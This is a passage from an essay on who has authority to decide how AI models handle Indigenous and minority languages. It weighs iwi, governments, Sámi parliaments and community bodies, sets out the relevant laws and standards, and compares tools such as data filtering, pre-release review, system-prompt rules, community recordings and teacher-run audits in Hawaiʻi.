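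The right authority also depends on the material. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (Brown, West and colleagues, 2026) places authority over research data with iwi (tribes), hapū (the groups that make up an iwi) or wider Māori collectives, as appropriate. Te Taka Keegan, a co-author, went to the three iwi of the woman who had recorded his synthetic voice. Google went to the Māori Language Commission about place names. Both choices make sense, because the voice belonged to one person from particular iwi and the names cover all of New Zealand. A greeting such as "kia ora" is harder, since every iwi uses it. Te Mātāwai, a board that a 2016 law set up to lead the revival of the language, draws most of its members from iwi and Māori language groups. It would be a natural body to ask about a general chatbot, though some iwi might still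 want to decide for themselves.

A state can speak for a language with some democratic authority. Maginative's *Welsh Government Partners with OpenAI to improve Welsh language ChatGPT* reports that the Welsh Government agreed to work with OpenAI on open archives of Welsh data, and that its minister said the language "belongs to us all". The article gives the number of Welsh speakers as 874,700, less than a third of the population, so most of the government's voters don't speak the language.

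When several bodies have a claim to decide for a language, a company can choose among them. Google worked on Inuktut with Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami, which represents Inuit across Canada. Microsoft and Meta went to the Government of Nunavut, whose territory has just over 30,000 Indigenous people. Neither body governs the Inuit of Greenland or Alaska. A company could look for an easy partner, though nothing suggests that any of these three did.

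### A language in two countries

Suppose a language has 9,000 speakers and three dialects. In one country, the 4,000 speakers of the northern dialect elect a tribal government, which wants a chatbot for its schools. The 2,000 speakers of the southern dialect have only a circle of elders, who want no AI in the language. Across the border, 3,000 people speak the eastern dialect. A state language institute there has approved the chatbot, but a speakers' association denies that the institute represents them.

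Bodies representing 7,000 of the 9,000 speakers (78%) are in favour if the institute counts as representing the eastern speakers, but the figure falls to 4,000 (44%) if it doesn't. A majority vote therefore can't settle the matter until everyone agrees on who represents those speakers. Requiring every dialect to agree would let the southern elders refuse a tool that northern schools want, and refuse it for southern speakers who disagree with them.

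A separate decision for each dialect seems fairer, but the software would have to tell the dialects apart. Suppose it identifies the dialect correctly 90% of the time, and every northern and southern speaker sends one message. It would wrongly refuse 400 northern messages and answer 200 southern ones against the elders' wishes. It would make more mistakes on short messages, because a greeting may be identical in both dialects.

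The dispute shrinks if each body decides about particular material instead of the whole language. The southern elders have a strong claim over recordings of southern speakers and over ceremonies that only their people perform, but a much weaker claim to stop northern schools from using northern text. A company could build a northern tool from northern material and label it as northern. The elders might still object that southern children will drift towards the dialect with a chatbot, and they could be right. But a drift that may not happen is a weak reason to give them a veto over the northern schools.

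The Sámi are better organised than the speakers in this example. They live in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, and elect a Sámi parliament in each of the first three. A United Nations transcript introduces Maren Storslett, who sits on the executive council of the Sámi parliament in Norway, as an expert in Sámi languages and artificial intelligence. A developer could hardly find a better candidate to decide for a language than an elected body with such a member. But people speak Northern Sámi in Norway, Sweden and Finland, so all three parliaments would need to agree on a decision for the whole language.

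Romani, which has many dialects and speakers across Europe, has no comparable parliament. Microsoft's *AI for Europe, in Europe's own languages* describes the company's support for ERIAC, a Roma-led cultural institute that will collect text and speech and build an open archive. ERIAC seems a sensible partner, but Romani speakers didn't elect it, and Microsoft decided whom to support.

Speakers within a single province can also disagree. The First Peoples' Cultural Council warned British Columbia's communities not to rush into AI partnerships, but The Logic (2026) reported hopes that new technology might help Kwak'wala, one of the province's languages. Sara Child, a Kwakiutl educator, told The Logic that the language was "trapped" in colonial systems of education. Sunaŵi, the wiki on AI and endangered languages, notes that communities' goals and concerns vary widely.

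### What the law requires

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples is a General Assembly resolution, not a treaty, so it doesn't by itself bind states or companies. Article 13 covers the right to revitalise languages and pass them on, and Article 31 covers the right to control cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. Neither mentions a right to stop other people from using a language. Canada, New Zealand and Australia voted against the Declaration in 2007 but later endorsed it.

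No national law in these three countries appears to let a language community approve or forbid a chatbot. Canada has gone furthest. A 2021 act requires its federal government to bring Canadian law into line with the Declaration, and a 2019 act recognises rights related to Indigenous languages. Both acts mainly put duties on the government. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that would have regulated AI companies, lapsed in January 2025.

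OCAP and CARE are standards, so they bind only those who adopt them, such as a university that signs a research agreement with a First Nation. A First Nation can write OCAP into its own laws, but it would have trouble enforcing those laws against a company in California. The legal scholar Margaret Yun-Pu Tu wrote in Policy Options that OCAP's place in national AI policy "remains limited".

In New Zealand, the Treaty of Waitangi binds the Crown, and courts generally enforce it only where a statute refers to it. A foreign AI company isn't a party to the Treaty. Brown and colleagues want universities to bring Treaty obligations into how they manage research data. The country's 2016 language law recognises te reo Māori as a taonga (treasure) but gives nobody the power to license software that writes it. Australia has passed no national act to implement the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous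 Peoples.

In a September 2026 article in the United Nations magazine *UN Chronicle*, Gio Lugo Miole and Jonghwi Park of the United Nations University ask for much more than the law requires. They want consent to cover an AI system's design, deployment, evaluation and revision. They also want Indigenous people to sit on the bodies that set standards and audit systems, instead of only giving advice, and they argue that some knowledge shouldn't be digitised at all. The article isn't UN policy, and the university's notice, *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples* (2026), calls it an opinion piece. In 2025, the UN's Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues also called for Indigenous participation in governing AI, according to UN DESA's *Ensuring Indigenous Peoples’ rights in the age of AI*, but its recommendations don't bind companies either.

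In October, UNESCO published *Turning global interest into support for Indigenous-led AI*, which gives the conclusions of a meeting it had convened in New York with Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre. According to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), the main proposal was for data commons, which are shared arrangements through which communities set the terms for using their language data. A six-month programme will train and mentor five or six Indigenous-led projects. AIthropology Lab points out that none of this is binding, and that Microsoft helped convene a discussion about data that technology companies want.

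A community therefore has to put its decision into effect by means other than a language law, such as controlling the data, signing a contract, or persuading a developer to adopt a rule.

### Keeping text out of training

The simplest way for a community to guard its website against scraping is to add a file called robots.txt, with instructions for crawlers to stay away. It costs nothing, but a crawler can ignore it. A login page is harder to get past, although it also puts off learners who might have found the site by chance.

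A developer can also filter the text. Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 pages in a language and a classifier finds 900 of them. The filter may also remove a few thousand pages in a larger related language, but that language has plenty of other text. The 100 missed pages are a bigger problem, as are dictionaries and grammars written mostly in English, which a classifier will probably label as English.

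A bigger problem is that a model trained without the data will be worse at the language but still not trained to decline, so it may produce more invented text. A developer who removes the data also needs a rule for when the model should decline. Users can restore some of the lost ability by putting a grammar in the prompt, as the Tulu experiment showed, and models already trained on the text will keep the ability they gained from it.

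Brown and colleagues argue that people can't govern data they can't find, and report that New Zealand's universities can't track the Māori research data they hold. A web crawl of billions of pages is much harder to search than a university's files.

### Approval before release

A community body could test a model and stop the developer from releasing it in the language. Speakers would do most of the work. If a company releases four models a year and each takes 20 hours to check, each language needs 80 hours of review a year. At $50 an hour, that is $4,000 a year per language, or $2 million for 500 languages. A large AI company could easily pay this, but if a language has only five elderly speakers, they might not be able to spare the time.

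Reviews like this have worked for tools built for one language, such as Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser. But Te Hiku owns its recogniser, so it could stop the release. A community reviewing someone else's chatbot would need a contract that let it stop the chatbot's release.

Pine also wants consent to continue after release, which some licences rule out. Meta released its Omnilingual ASR models under Apache 2.0, which it can't revoke if a community later changes its mind. A community that is unsure about a model should therefore ask the developer to keep it on a server that someone can switch off.

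### Rules for declining or referring

Developers can also tell a model how to handle particular requests. Anthropic advises programmers to set the reply language in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that apply throughout a conversation. A community's decision could go there too, for example as an instruction not to recite healing songs and to refer the user to the community's language centre.

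Running a single instruction takes almost no compute, but keeping an accurate list of decisions for thousands of languages takes more work. Someone has to record who made each decision, which dialect and material it covers, and when to ask again. The developer could keep the list, but communities would probably trust it more if an independent organisation did.

A rule can fail because the software doesn't recognise the language from a few words, or because the user asks for a restricted song in English. A rule that covers too much would stop a speaker from getting help with her own letter. Instructions in one company's app don't apply to other apps that use the same model. Training the rule into the model would cover all of those apps, but the rule would then take longer to change.

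The reply should also explain why the model refused, as OpenAI promises to do when it leaves something out for legal reasons, so that the learner can ask someone in the community instead of trying another chatbot.

### Answers from the community's own recordings

If the community has already recorded the greeting, a model can play the recording instead of writing its own. Smithsonian Magazine describes Skobot, a toy that listens to a child and chooses a suitable recording to play. It may choose the wrong recording, but it can't invent a word. The magazine also describes Masheli, a chatbot that converses in Choctaw and English and draws on a collection of animal stories.

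A general chatbot could send the learner's request to a language centre's server, then play her a recording of a real person saying the phrase and name the speaker. If the speaker's family later wanted the recording withdrawn, the centre could delete it so that the next learner wouldn't hear it, which is much easier than removing a phrase from a trained model.

The community has to record the phrases, index them and keep the server running. The developer has to build the connection and agree not to keep copies of the recordings or train on them. Recordings can cover greetings and stories but not a question about a tax form. If the centre's funding runs out, the chatbot will go back to guessing unless its rules forbid guessing. Sharing a server among many communities would spread the cost. UNESCO's data commons might eventually allow this, and so might the Mozilla Data Collective, which Pollard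 describes as a platform where communities upload data on their own terms.

### Teachers as auditors in Hawaiʻi

An outside audit looks for faults in a system that the auditors don't run. Zhao and colleagues designed audit tools with 22 educators from two public elementary schools on Oʻahu, in four one-hour workshops in March 2025. Hawaiʻi's public schools have to teach Hawaiian language and culture. Fifteen of the 22 educators already used AI in their teaching. Half had seen biased output in that work. One had noticed ChatGPT confusing two traditional stories about Māui, one about finding the islands and the other about catching the sun.

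The educators suggested three kinds of tool. One would trace who wrote a source and who taught that person. Another would show whose perspectives a text includes and leaves out. The third would flag doubtful output, partly so that pupils could learn to recognise it themselves. The researchers combined several of these ideas in a design for a browser extension that would work with different chatbots. Teachers would report problems to a shared database on local computers, and less experienced teachers could pass doubtful cases to someone with more knowledge.

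That last feature matters because the educators differed a good deal in what they knew. When the researchers showed one group a false image of an *ʻohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp, its members said they had never heard of one. Most participants found a maths puzzle about picking pineapples offensive because of plantations' role in Hawaiʻi's colonisation, but some in the same group saw no bias in it. An audit that gave every educator an equal vote could easily approve the false image of the stamp.

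Workshop participants also disagreed about who should run the system. One group favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to leave it to each school. These were only a few elementary school educators on one island, and speakers of a language that spans two countries will probably find it harder to agree.

An audit system would need people to collect trusted sources, check reports and settle disputes. The participants received a $40 gift card for their hour, but the study doesn't establish who would pay for years of this work. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may have little incentive to maintain such tools. Their system is only a design, so nobody knows how many errors it would catch. The participants were volunteers, and the workshops included no pupils or cultural practitioners.

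The developer could ignore the reports from even a good audit. But the educators rarely asked for influence over the companies. They mostly wanted to decide whether to use a particular lesson plan, or whether to use AI at all. A school can act on such a decision the same day without anyone's permission. Changing the model would take a contract or a law that obliged the developer to respond.

### When nobody with authority has spoken

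For most languages, no representative body has told developers what it wants. Developers generally treat this silence as permission, which gives companies an incentive never to ask. If they treated silence as refusal instead, speakers with no organised body would get no help, possibly forever, and they may be the ones with the fewest other services.

A better default would depend on whether the developer can undo what it does. A developer can stop its model from answering everyday questions if a community later objects, but it can't recall a synthetic voice or an openly released model, or make people forget a sacred story its model has shared.

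| Request or action | Default until someone with authority decides |
|---|---|
| Correct a letter that the user has written | Help |
| Give an everyday greeting | Answer if confident enough, and name a community source where one exists |
| Recite a ceremonial song or restricted story | Decline in every language, and explain why |
| Imitate an identifiable person's voice | Decline without consent from that person or, after their death, the family |
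| Collect new recordings or openly release a model for the language | Wait, and ask first |

This default has drawbacks. The everyday greeting still comes from text that people never agreed to share, so those who want consent before any use will reject the default. The model will also withhold some songs that look ceremonial but that the community is happy to teach.

The developer should also have to ask the communities whose languages its model writes. It could publish a list of those languages, contact the representative bodies it can find, and name someone to handle objections. It shouldn't require a group to prove that it represents every speaker before doing anything about an objection. A family that wants a dead relative's voice withdrawn needs to show only that it is the relative's family. Someone who wants the model to stop writing the language altogether needs a much broader mandate,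 because they are asking on behalf of thousands of people.

The company would still judge who has that mandate, which is a serious weakness. An independent body could decide instead. The new coalition's secretariat might be able to do this, since it will already be tracking members' promises, but the coalition would first have to include language communities in its governance.
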